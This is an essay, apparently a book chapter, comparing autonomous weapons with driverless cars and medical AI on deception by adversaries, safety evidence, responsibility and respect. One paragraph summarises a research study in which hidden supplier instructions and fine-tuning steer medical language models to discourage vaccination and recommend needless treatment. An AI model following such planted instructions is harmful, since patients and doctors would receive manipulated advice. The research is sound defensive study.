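Surrender is particularly difficult for a machine to recognise. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, argues that a machine can identify a soldier much more easily than it can tell that he has dropped his weapon, left cover and raised his hands. The signals also vary. A tank crew typically turns the gun turret backwards, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the tank. A submarine may surface and fly a white flag. Sparrow thinks machines might learn to recognise such signals, but says that aircraft have no widely accepted way to surrender. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* disagrees, saying that aircraft can signal surrender by waggling their wings.

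Machines have improved since Sparrow wrote that even the best lacked robust object recognition on the move. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* reports that some autonomous platforms can already recognise gestures of surrender. It is harder to tell whether the gesture is sincere. If a weapon spares everyone who raises their hands, enemies can raise theirs when it arrives and start shooting again when it leaves.

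The law doesn't require a machine to infer intentions that nobody has expressed, but that doesn't help when a soldier drops his rifle in front of the machine and has another behind a wall.

Even soldiers who surrender honestly can cause difficulties, since an autonomous weapon probably can't take prisoners. Sparrow suggests that soldiers who surrender to a machine may be entitled to rejoin the war after a reasonable time if nobody comes to take them into custody. If they do, their enemies may start to regard every surrender to a machine as a trick.

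Suppose 100 soldiers surrender to autonomous weapons and 20 of them are pretending. If the weapons hold their fire, 20 fighters get away. If the army programs the weapons to ignore raised hands, they kill 80 people who were sincerely surrendering. Since only a machine is at risk, the army can accept a doubtful surrender, unless the pretenders can go on to attack people.

People also disagree about how reliably the machine must recognise surrender. It might have to do so as often as real soldiers do, as often as soldiers would if they made every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. Sparrow doesn't choose between these standards, but thinks that people who believe a surrendered soldier has a right to protection should demand at least the second. Otherwise they would accept that an army owes him less when it sends a machine.

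Armies could give soldiers electronic beacons that signal surrender, but Sparrow doubts that insurgents would have them. If weapons accepted no other signal, a soldier who had lost his beacon could not surrender. Requiring a person to approve every attack would remove much of the advantage of an autonomous weapon, which can act quickly or without a radio link. Sparrow prefers to confine the weapons to settings where surrender is easy to recognise or rare.

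The time between launch and attack also matters. A torpedo can travel for up to 40 minutes, and the target ship may surrender before it hits. Sparrow thinks the officer who fired it has done nothing wrong if the ship had given no sign of surrender before the launch. An underwater drone that searches a wide area for ships is different, because nobody has checked whether the ship it finds has surrendered. The Harpy partly shares this problem because it selects its target radar after launch.

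### Cars and clinics have opponents too

Defenders of the parity argument can reply that people deceive civilian machines too. According to Kwik, in 2019 the Chinese company Tencent hid a pattern in the picture on a roadside screen, which made passing Teslas turn on their windscreen wipers.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built programs to detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer (*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, 2018). They then made all three misclassify altered images, some of which looked unchanged to people. The attacks worked with and without inside knowledge of the programs. The eye program did the same job as LumineticsCore, but the researchers did not test that product.

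In some ways, medical programs are easier to deceive than self-driving cars. Clinics take scans in standard positions and lighting, so an altered image doesn't have to work from different angles or in different weather. Specialists often disagree about borderline scans, which makes tampering hard to prove. Hospitals are also slow to update their software. As late as 2013, most American hospitals were using a list of disease codes published in 1978.

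People can make a lot of money by deceiving a medical program. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that fraud cost American health care as much as $272 billion in 2011. Some clinics already choose billing codes that exaggerate what they did, which the researchers say is arguably an attack on the programs that decide payments. If insurers start requiring a program to confirm diagnoses, a dishonest clinic will have a reason to alter scans. A drug company might also alter scans in a clinical trial, since a successful cancer drug can bring in more than a billion dollars within a few years.

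More recent work examines language models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, from 2025, used 1,200 patients' notes to test attacks on three OpenAI models. The attacks were meant to make the models discourage COVID-19 vaccination, prescribe ibuprofen more often and recommend unnecessary scans. In one version, the attacker is the company that supplies the tool and writes instructions its users never see, so the model may be manipulated even when patient and doctor both want the right answer.

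Civilian machines are therefore vulnerable too, but the experiments mainly show how well a deception works once somebody tries it (the 80% in the example of the disguised fighters), not how often people try (the 30%). Suppose fraudsters alter one scan in 10,000 and always succeed. A program with an ordinary error rate of 1% would then have a total error rate of about 1.01%. A weakness that is disastrous in a weapon can therefore barely change a hospital's error rate, although it would still matter to the patient whose scan they altered.

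No common count of attacks covers all these uses, so the comparison can only be rough.

| Machine | Who might deceive it | What they stand to gain | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Enemy forces | Survival, and wasted enemy ammunition | Frequent decoys in Ukraine, but little evidence of their effect on autonomous targeting |
| Medical program | Clinics, insurers, drug companies and software suppliers | Money | Widespread billing fraud, and experiments with altered scans and instructions |
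| Driverless car | Pranksters, thieves or someone with a grudge | Usually little | Demonstrations by researchers |

The gap between lethal targeting and these civilian uses could narrow. Fraudsters will have more reason to attack medical programs if more payments depend on them. Thieves can stop a driverless taxi that always brakes for pedestrians by standing in front of it, without confusing its sensors. This resembles the compliance paradox, since the thieves exploit the car's good behaviour.

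A lasting difference from medicine is that most deception in war is legal, and the government best placed to stop it is often the one that benefits. Altering a medical scan for money is a crime, and insurers, police and courts have reason to look for it. Patients can also help correct a mistake by asking for another scan, but a farmer whom a weapon has misclassified as a fighter may not know that the weapon is there.

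## Does the safety record of cars and medical systems count as evidence for weapons?

Driverless taxis now have a long safety record, but it comes from streets where hardly anyone tries to deceive them. Well before these taxis existed, defenders of autonomous weapons argued that we may, and perhaps must, use a machine that makes fewer harmful mistakes than a person. The taxis seem to meet that condition. Whether their record is evidence about weapons depends on what the argument requires and how the taxis' safety was measured.

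### From fewer mistakes to a duty

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for armed robots in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He thought they could eventually behave more ethically than soldiers, and that this was worth pursuing even if they remained imperfect. Robots don't get angry or frightened. They could have better sensors than soldiers and hold their fire when in doubt, because they have no life to protect. According to The World (2013), he assumed that wars will continue and that armies will eventually use autonomous systems in them. But in 2015 he recommended limiting the robots to intense wars between states and to special missions such as clearing rooms or countering snipers.

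The philosopher Don Howard defends Arkin in Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*. He cites the American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. Howard argues that a drone built to Arkin's design would have carried a list of protected places and not fired on the hospital unless a person overrode it. That may be right, but only if someone had loaded the hospital's coordinates correctly.

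Bradley Strawser, who helped devise the sociopathic soldier example, argued in 2010 that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to lethal danger it could avoid while still completing the mission. He called this the principle of unnecessary risk, and concluded that armies should replace piloted aircraft with remotely piloted drones wherever they would lose no significant capability. But he refused to extend this conclusion to autonomous weapons, because he thought the objections to them were strong enough to override the principle.

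Erich Riesen, writing on the Blog of the APA, thinks Strawser should have extended his argument. A drone pilot in Nevada is already safe from enemy fire, but not from trauma or guilt. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, cites research that drone pilots suffer post-traumatic stress at about the same rate as pilots in the cockpit. Riesen therefore counts psychological and moral risk as well as lethal risk, and concludes that states would have to use autonomous weapons if they merely matched the average human-controlled system in following the laws of war. He adds that armies can put machines in danger more readily than people, so they could equip the machines with nonlethal weapons, or have them destroy rifles without killing the owners. He admits remotely controlled machines could do this too.

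| Argument | Who should become safer | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Arkin's | Mainly civilians | Robots break the laws of war less often than soldiers, and obeying those laws makes war morally better |
| Strawser's | The army's own soldiers | The war is just, the army loses little capability, and no objection is stronger |
| Riesen's | The army's own soldiers, including their mental health | The weapon obeys the laws of war as well as human-controlled systems, and nothing else would reduce the risk as much |
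| For driverless cars | Everyone on the road | The cars do less harm per mile than the drivers they replace, and people don't travel so much more that the gain disappears |

Riesen sets a lower standard for the machine than Arkin does, but someone would still have to measure whether the machine meets it. The Swedish breast-screening trial needed more than 100,000 women just to establish that cancers between screenings were no more common with AI. The figures in epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) give a plausible range from 35% rarer to 18% more common, which only just met the limit the researchers had set for "not worse".

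### The taxis' record

The latest independent comparison is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's taxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes that injured someone. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for the taxis and 4.06 for people.

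Raw crash reports would have been misleading, because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, which left 736 reports from several companies. They then kept the 22% they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 64 of these involved a Waymo taxi driving itself with no human supervisor.

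Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed anyone. It counts every crash regardless of fault and gives more weight to human crash rates in the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most.

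Even this distance is too short to judge deaths separately. If human drivers in these cities had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, we would expect 2.7 fatal crashes in 271 million miles, with about a 7% chance of none. A record of no fatal crashes would therefore not quite meet the usual 95% standard of proof.

Streetsblog NYC's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects to comparing Waymo's taxis with the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo answers that it wants to know how its taxis change the present situation, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles that compared the taxis with newer cars, which have better safety equipment. The taxis had 90% fewer injury claims than newer cars and 92% fewer than all cars, so older cars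 explain little of the result. The taxis do have easier conditions in some respects, since they keep to pre-mapped urban roads, as Quartz (2026) points out, and rarely drive in snow.

### What medical regulators ask for

Most medical AI programs reach American patients with much less evidence than this. Under the usual route, called 510(k), the maker has to show that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* explains that this route does not require trials on patients. The maker of a new kind of product, as LumineticsCore was in 2018, has to prove that the product itself is safe and effective.

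Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for public evidence on every AI medical device that American regulators had authorised by December 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026). They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices. Only three of the trials mainly measured what happened to patients, such as whether they died or fell seriously ill, and most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy. The search could have missed some studies, and regulators hold safety data they don't publish. But untested programs can perform very badly. One for detecting sepsis, which more than half of American hospitals installed, missed 67% of the patients who had it and raised alerts for 18% of everyone in hospital.

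A defender of autonomous weapons could fairly ask why a targeting program should meet a higher standard than medical software. One answer is that medicine's standard is too low, as Abulibdeh and colleagues think. Another is that medicine has ways of catching a bad program after it is in use. A doctor can notice that a patient has sepsis even if no alarm went off. Manufacturers must report malfunctions and can withdraw a faulty product. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalls among 903 devices. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, though with so few recalls the difference is only suggestive.

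Regulators may come to depend more on monitoring products after they are in use. In a 2026 discussion paper about generative AI in medicine, the FDA conceded that a program's possible inputs may be too varied for anyone to test a representative sample, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The FDA proposes to combine tests before use with monitoring afterwards. A weapon in a crowded town also faces more situations than anyone could test, so its makers would need to monitor it in use too.

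### Could anyone measure a weapon this way?

In 2016 Horowitz wrote that convincing evidence about autonomous weapons was hard to gather because they mostly did not exist. Armies have since begun to use some, so the problem now is to find out how they perform.

Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven as well as the number of crashes. Waymo volunteers its mileage but other companies don't, so IIHS could count 50 crashes by Cruise, a rival, but couldn't say whether that was a lot. An army would have to publish how often its weapons attacked, and choose whether to divide their errors by the number of people attacked or the number examined. Suppose a weapon examines 10,000 people, attacks ten of them and is wrong about two. The army could truthfully say that the weapon was wrong about 20% of the people it attacked or, if it made no other mistakes, 0.02% of the people it examined.

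A comparison of machines and soldiers would also have to account for where the attacks took place. Suppose both are equally prone to error, making wrongful attacks 1% of the time on an open front line and 10% of the time in a town. If 90% of the machines' attacks are on the front line, but only 50% of the soldiers' are, the machines' overall error rate is 1.9% and the soldiers' is 5.5%. The machines' rate is 65% lower only because they make a larger share of their attacks where errors are less likely. Waymo corrects for this kind of difference by weighting neighbourhoods. An army could do the same if it kept equally good records of its soldiers' attacks.

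Those records would also provide the human baseline that Arkin's argument lacks. His main evidence about soldiers was a US Army survey of troops who had served in Iraq. Their answers showed that some tolerated torture, some had committed or seen war crimes, and some did not know what counted as one. This is good evidence that soldiers often fall short of the law, but it does not give a rate of wrongful deaths per attack. Without that rate, no one can show that a robot does better than soldiers in the way that Waymo's taxis did better than the human baseline of 4.06 crashes per million miles.

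A useful comparison would take a manageable number of attacks. If a weapon made 299 attacks without a wrongful death, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of later attacks would cause one, as long as they were similar. But somebody would have to determine whether each death was wrongful.

After a car crash, police can usually find the people who were hurt. After an airstrike, the attackers may not control the area or have access to the bodies, and a dead man in ordinary clothes may have been a fighter or a civilian. Suppose a machine's attacks kill 100 people, and investigators can identify only 40, of whom four are civilians. The true share of civilians could be anywhere from 4% to 64%, depending on who the other 60 were. If 20% of the people killed by soldiers are civilians, nobody can tell whether the machine did better. An army might use the weapon's own video and labels to classify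 the other 60, but it would then probably conclude that nearly all of them were fighters, because the weapon attacked them after labelling them as fighters.

Undercounting can hide any real difference in safety. If an army undercounted deaths from its machines by a factor of 31, about the gap that Khan and Gopal found in Iraq, and compared the result with an outside investigator's count for soldiers, the machines would look about 97% safer even if they were no safer. In driving, the bias makes automated cars look less safe, because companies report more of their crashes than ordinary drivers do.

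Waymo has a commercial interest in looking safe, but it doesn't control all the evidence. Federal regulators require crash reports and can investigate a company that leaves something out. Injured people can call the police or sue, and insurers would lose money if they relied on an inflated safety record. The law of war has no equivalent regulator. Article 36 leaves each state to review its own new weapons, and Howard notes that only a few states have certified that they regularly do this.

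Horowitz thinks armies are very unlikely to adopt autonomous munitions unless these are demonstrably better than what they have, because commanders want weapons they can control. Armies therefore have a strong reason to find out whether a missile hits the right radar or endangers their own troops, but much less reason to find out whether the people it harms near the target were civilians.

### Obeying the law without understanding it

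Progress in automated driving was one reason Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, reconsidered Arkin's argument. Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, agrees that it's hard to imagine a better moral reason for autonomous weapons than reducing avoidable harm. But he thinks Arkin underestimated how hard it is to follow the law.

Laws range from rules as specific as a computer command to ones nearly as general as "treat people with respect". Many use vague words. Armies must take "all reasonable precautions" at sea and in the air to avoid civilian losses, and how strict that rule is depends entirely on what "reasonable" means. Laws also depend on one another. A 1907 treaty forbids soldiers to kill enemies "treacherously", and lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination, which nobody could work out from the sentence alone. In some counterinsurgency campaigns, the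 rules of engagement let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be helping the wounded, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons. A machine would have to reconcile that permission with the purpose of the rules that protect medical care.

These difficulties are real, but driving has versions of them too. Traffic law also requires reasonable care, and a driverless taxi has to determine when it may cross a solid line to get round a fallen tree. Schieman acknowledged that technology might overcome these difficulties sooner than expected, and language models have since become much better at handling vague words and conflicting instructions.

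Schieman also considers a reply on Arkin's behalf, that a weapon may not need to understand the law if its behaviour complies with it. Schieman is somewhat sympathetic to this, but worries about machines that learn from examples. Such a machine might learn a rule very close to "never target civilians", such as "don't target civilians in circumstances like these", and its makers might not be able to tell which rule it had learned until circumstances changed.

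The same could be true of a driverless taxi. We don't know exactly what its software has learned about pedestrians, and it may contain no representation of why hitting one is bad. We can tolerate this because the taxis have driven among pedestrians for hundreds of millions of miles and seldom injured one. A long record partly makes up for not knowing how the machine works, at least in similar conditions. Without such a record, Schieman's worry is much more serious for weapons.

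### How far the driving record reaches

The record of driverless taxis disproves the general objection that software could never cope with a disorderly street full of people. The taxis have detected pedestrians and cyclists, and roughly predicted what they will do, over millions of miles. An armed robot could use similar sensors and software to find people, but telling which of them an army may attack is a different task that the taxis never attempt.

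Machines don't get tired, drunk or frightened, whether they carry passengers or weapons. How much this helps depends on how much of the harm people do comes from such causes. If fatigue, panic and revenge cause 30% of soldiers' wrongful killings, eliminating those causes can prevent at most 30% of them. Bad intelligence and bad orders would still affect the machine. Impairment and inattention may cause a much larger share of road deaths, so eliminating them could prevent a larger share.

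The measured reduction in crashes does not carry over to weapons, and applying it even to another city can be risky. In the IIHS study, the taxis' crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the taxis had driven relatively little. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, after 21 million miles there. The IIHS and Waymo figures cover different kinds of crash, but the taxis seem to have done well in Austin. Nobody could have been sure of that from the Phoenix results, and a battlefield differs from Phoenix much more than Austin does.

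The driving record, then, supports research on autonomous weapons more than their use. Riesen himself reaches a similar conclusion on the Blog of the APA, where he argues against banning the weapons now and says that only evidence can show whether they will be reliable. But Waymo defends putting cars on the road early, citing a RAND study which found that more people would die if we waited for a much safer car than if we deployed one only slightly safer than human drivers. That reasoning is harder to accept for weapons, because we would first have to know that the weapon was slightly safer, and the people who bore the risk while it improved would mostly be foreign civilians.

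An army could test a targeting program without giving it control of a weapon, by running it alongside human drone operators and recording whom it would have attacked. Howard proposes that states also demonstrate their weapons in realistic tests, under guidelines based on Article 36. Both methods could expose a bad program before it killed anyone, though neither would show how enemies respond once the weapon is in use.

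Evidence from use is probably easiest to get for weapons that defend against missiles and aircraft. Horowitz notes that many navies have had guns with an automatic mode for decades. Radar can record what these weapons fire at, and wreckage may show what they hit. Their mistakes can also kill friendly forces. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, so both governments had reason to find out why.

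## Do objections about responsibility and respect apply only to weapons?

We can know why a machine killed someone without knowing who should be held responsible for the death. Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that if a weapon is autonomous enough, there may be nobody we could fairly hold responsible.

### Nobody to put on trial

Sparrow imagines a robot aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. This is no malfunction. The machine knows that they want to surrender, and it has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

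1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers can't, because a machine that learns from experience makes choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander can't, because orders influence such a machine but don't determine what it does.
4. The machine can't, because we can't punish something that doesn't suffer.
5. So an army may not use such a weapon.

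Sparrow compares the designers to parents whose children have grown up and left home. Whether the commander is responsible depends on the weapon. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will go astray, and is responsible if one does. Sparrow thinks existing weapons are similar, so the argument applies only to future machines that really choose for themselves, not to the Harpy. We could fine or destroy such a machine, but Sparrow thinks this would be punishment only if the machine's suffering mattered to us, so that we would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

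Only the first premise mentions war. The other three would be just as true of a delivery van or a program that sets drug doses, if it learned and chose in the same way. Andreas Matthias had already described the general problem in 2004 and named it the responsibility gap. In Simpson and Müller's summary of his view, the gap arises when engineers design a system to adapt to its surroundings, because nobody can then fully predict what it will do.

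Sparrow defends the first premise partly by arguing that we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody has to answer for killing them. Their relatives are also entitled to know who killed them and why, and courts can't deter war crimes with nobody to charge. Most of this applies to roads too. A dead pedestrian's family wants the same answers. We accept some road deaths for which nobody answers, such as one caused by a driver's first, unforeseeable heart attack, but Sparrow allows for such accidents in war as well. He objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, and this objection would seem to apply to cars that did the same.

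### Child soldiers and learner drivers

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too young to be responsible for what they do. Simpson and Müller think the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. They accept that sometimes nobody is fully responsible for a killing. When two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in England in 1993, nobody was fully responsible if the boys' parents couldn't have foreseen it. But nobody had armed those boys or sent them to kill. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, abducted children, armed them and led them into attacks, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that he and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings.

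They add that it is negligent to give a learner driver the keys and not go along, even if the learner is almost competent. By the same reasoning, an officer who deploys a machine that is almost able to make moral decisions is responsible for its unjust killings.

This works well when the army was reckless to send the machine, but it is less convincing when the army had good reason to trust the machine. A learner who passes the driving test takes over responsibility for her driving from her instructor, but a machine that passes its tests can't take over responsibility in that way.

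Simpson and Müller respond by separating responsibility from blame. A weapon that meets a sensible tolerance level may still kill a civilian, even if the commander uses it only as instructed. Nobody is then to blame, because everybody has done what morality required, but someone may still be responsible in the sense of owing compensation, like the maker of the malaria drug. On this account, a gap in blame remains, but a well-made bridge, medicine or taxi can leave the same gap.

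Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that automated cars and military robots are junior partners to people rather than machines acting alone, since people set their goals, supervise them, and stop or update them when they perform badly. Similarly, if an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, we hold the adult responsible even if the child holds the gun and does most of the work. A machine's unpredictability doesn't remove this responsibility, since someone who knowingly switches on a dangerous device that behaves at random is responsible for the harm it does.

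Nyholm would look for the responsible person by asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who broadly understands how it works. The answers may be clearer for weapons than for cars, because officers and military engineers belong to one organisation with a common purpose. A car's owner decides where it goes while the manufacturer decides how it drives, and the two may have no connection beyond the sale.

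Supervision can be weak, though. *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) describes the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 while pushing her bicycle across a road. The software calculated 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking to prevent erratic driving. The company relied on a safety driver, whom the system wasn't designed to alert and who had probably been watching a television show. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. There was no legal gap in responsibility, but much of the blame fell on a person whose job required staying alert for hours with nothing to do, which few people can do. An officer told to watch 50 armed drones could be in the same position. Nyholm also accepts that real gaps could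 appear if people lost control of a machine altogether.

Armies can also spread responsibility more widely. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* attributes it to the whole chain of command instead of one culprit. Rivers (2026), in *Robots from Venus, Robots from Mars*, proposes giving the weapon a legal duty not to attack civilians, arguing that it is something like an employee of the army. Existing law has similar features. Employers must pay for many wrongs that their employees commit at work, and a company can have legal duties without having a mind.

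### What happens after a wrongful death

Eggert points out that people can owe compensation for a harm without being morally responsible for it, for instance because they caused it or benefited from it. Road law in many places already works this way. According to Chesterman, New Zealand, Israel, Sweden and a dozen American states have schemes that pay people injured in crashes regardless of who was at fault. A British law of 2018 extends compulsory insurance to self-driving cars, and the insurance covers the person in the driving seat as well as other victims. Chesterman expects manufacturers to bear more of the cost as software takes over the driving, and to recover it by raising the price of cars.

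Victims can also sue the manufacturer. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, killed a young woman standing beside a parked car. The driver had been reaching for his phone. In August 2025 the jury put two-thirds of the responsibility on him and one-third on Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. In Europe, software counts as a product under a directive, which governments must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive also lets courts presume a product was defective if a defect is likely but the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it.

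Injured patients often find it harder to get compensation. In a malpractice claim, they usually have to prove that a doctor or hospital fell below the professional standard and that this caused the injury. If a radiologist reasonably relied on a program that missed a tumour, the claim may fail. The patient could sue the program's maker instead, but a program can miss some tumours without being defective. This leaves the gap in blame that Simpson and Müller describe, and most countries have no general insurance scheme to fill it.

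Civilians harmed in war have the least recourse. Additional Protocol I makes a state liable to pay compensation for breaking the rules of war, but normally only other governments can make the claim, and a lawful attack that kills civilians creates no such duty. In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan called in an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, which killed around 100 people, many of them civilians. Although it was known that he had given the order, prosecutors dropped the case against him, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the country's law on official liability didn't cover its forces' operations abroad. Germany gave families $5,000 each without accepting liability. Even a voluntary payment is unlikely if the army doesn't acknowledge the death.

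The colonel was human, so these remedies can't be weak because of the machine. But having no human to blame could matter more in war than on the road. If nobody is to blame for a crash, an insurer can still pay. After a massacre, there is usually no insurer, and the only effective remedy may be a criminal trial, which needs a defendant.

Money may not satisfy the families. Nyholm discusses John Danaher's idea of a retribution gap, in which people want to see someone punished for what a robot did but can find nobody who deserves it. That could happen as easily after a driverless taxi crash as after an air strike. Chesterman thinks that traffic offences by driverless cars may come to look like "errors to be debugged". A victim's family might well feel insulted if the response to a death were a software update, even though the update would protect other pedestrians better than sending someone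 to prison.

### Fewer deaths or more redress?

Eggert considers a choice between preventing wrongs and being able to redress them. Suppose that soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign, and that courts could find every culprit and compensate every family. Machines would wrongly kill only 60, but nobody would answer for those deaths. Eggert sees value in redress, so if the numbers were equal we should prefer the soldiers. But it would be perverse to choose 40 more deaths for the sake of redress. Rights to compensation matter because people's lives matter, and preventing wrongs should come first. Eggert leaves open how much weight redress should have when prevention is also at stake.

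The figures of 100 and 60 may not stay fixed, however. If commanders know that nobody will face trial, they may take less care, and the 60 could become 120. Sparrow's worry about deterrence is partly about this. A lack of accountability can therefore lead to more deaths, and anyone who compares only the first year's deaths will miss them.

Governments can also make the choice less stark. Eggert considers whether users of autonomous machines could accept responsibility in advance. An army could promise to investigate every death its machines caused and pay compensation for every civilian they killed. Volvo's chief executive made a similar promise in 2015, when he said the company would accept liability for its cars when they drove themselves. Road law already comes close to giving victims the same redress no matter who is driving. The main obstacle to doing the same for weapons is that governments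 don't want to pay.

### Killing without respect

Sparrow's other objection would remain even if somebody always took the blame. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow starts from Thomas Nagel's view that whatever we do to a person intentionally must be "aimed at him as a subject". Even in war, someone who decides to kill should recognise that the target is a person who might have had a right to be spared. When a machine decides, nobody relates to the victim in this way. This objection is about what the victim is owed, so it differs from the right-reasons argument, which is about the state of mind behind a killing.

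Sparrow concedes that this strong version works only if the robot is the killer. If the robot is a tool, the killer is the officer who launched it, and officers already launch cruise missiles at people they know nothing about. In their reply, also called *Robots and Respect*, Jenkins and Purves make the same comparison with accepted weapons.

Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), examines why people call some weapons evil in themselves. The common explanation that these weapons can't distinguish soldiers from civilians seems incomplete, since an army can fence off and mark a minefield, and we wouldn't need a separate category of evil weapons if distinction were the whole problem. Another explanation, that they cause too much suffering, also applies to many weapons that people accept. If these explanations fail, disrespect might be a better one. It might also condemn some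 accepted weapons, but that needn't worry Sparrow, who had already argued in 2007 that anti-personnel mines show contempt for life because nobody decides whom they kill.

Sparrow also makes a weaker version of the objection, which accepts that the robot is only a tool. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no pain, but it is a war crime because of what it expresses, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on custom. Sparrow thinks people's revulsion at killer robots shows that, by our present customs, sending a machine to kill someone also expresses contempt.

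Simpson and Müller reply that customs can change. Shoppers disliked self-checkout machines until they got used to them, and hardly anyone now thinks artillery more disrespectful than a sword. The revulsion may already be weaker than Sparrow supposed, since people in most of the countries Jungherr and colleagues surveyed leaned towards accepting an autonomous defence system. Sparrow could answer that we should still follow a custom while it lasts, as we do with customs about treating corpses. But an objection that depends on custom can't support a permanent ban by itself.

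The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* compares an autonomous weapon to a machine that sentences defendants in court. A human judge can ask whether she would have done the same in the defendant's place, and may show mercy. The machine can't, so letting it pass sentence seems wrong even if the sentence is correct. The article still defends the weapons, arguing that if a policy sometimes helps a person and never makes them worse off, whoever follows it acts for that person's sake, which is a way of respecting them. A more accurate weapon might meet that test for civilians.

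"Never" is a hard condition to meet, though. The plumber whose pipes look like a mounted gun is worse off with the machine. The reply also has little force for an enemy soldier, who is more likely to die if the machine is more accurate.

### Refused by a machine, or hit by one

Suppose a health insurer's program refuses to pay for a woman's operation. The refusal is an intentional decision about her, so Nagel's rule applies. She may have facts to offer that the program didn't collect, and she can't appeal to it for sympathy. Her complaint seems at least as strong as the soldier's, because she, unlike him, expected someone to hear her case. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary, though a program may assist.

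However, her complaint is about the refusal, not about machines in medicine generally. Few people would feel slighted when LumineticsCore finds damage in a photograph of their eye, because it reports a fact, as a blood test does. She might also prefer a consistent program to a clerk who disliked her accent. Unlike the soldier, who is dead, she can appeal the refusal.

Nagel's rule about intentional treatment doesn't cover a pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi in an ordinary crash, because the car didn't aim at him. He could reasonably feel disrespected if the company had programmed its cars to count a pedestrian's life at a quarter of a passenger's, but the disrespect would come from the people who made that choice. A bystander whom a weapon kills as a side effect is in much the same position. The rule does cover the farmer whose shovel looks like a rifle, because the weapon picks him out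 and attacks him. The respect objection therefore applies only to people who are targeted, which includes some patients but excludes many of the civilians who die in war.

### Chesterman's three problems

Chesterman argues that autonomy raises three distinct problems that people treat as one. Cars raise a problem of managing risk, which better engineering and modest legal changes can mostly solve. Weapons raise the moral question of whether a machine should make the decision at all. When public authorities leave decisions to software, the problem is legitimacy, because a government must reach its decisions in the proper way as well as get them right.

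We can test the division by asking what would remove each complaint. If fewer mistakes would be enough, the complaint is about risk. In 2018 an English tribunal considered a tax notice that a computer had generated without any officer's name on it. The judge held that the law required a decision by a real officer. That complaint was about legitimacy, because correct arithmetic would not have saved the notice. In Australia's "Robo-debt" scheme, by contrast, software sent out demands for overpaid welfare, and about one in five recipients got them wrongly because the program applied an incomplete version of the law. A more accurate program would have removed much of that complaint, even though the demands came from a public authority.

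Weapons and cars don't each raise just one kind of objection either. When a ship's automatic gun fires at an incoming missile, most people worry only about the risk that it will hit the wrong thing. Executives at Mercedes-Benz have said that their self-driving cars would put passengers first, and whether a company may do that doesn't depend on how many crashes the cars prevent. The patient whose insurer refused the operation wants reasons and a hearing, as she would from a government, even though the insurer may be a private company.

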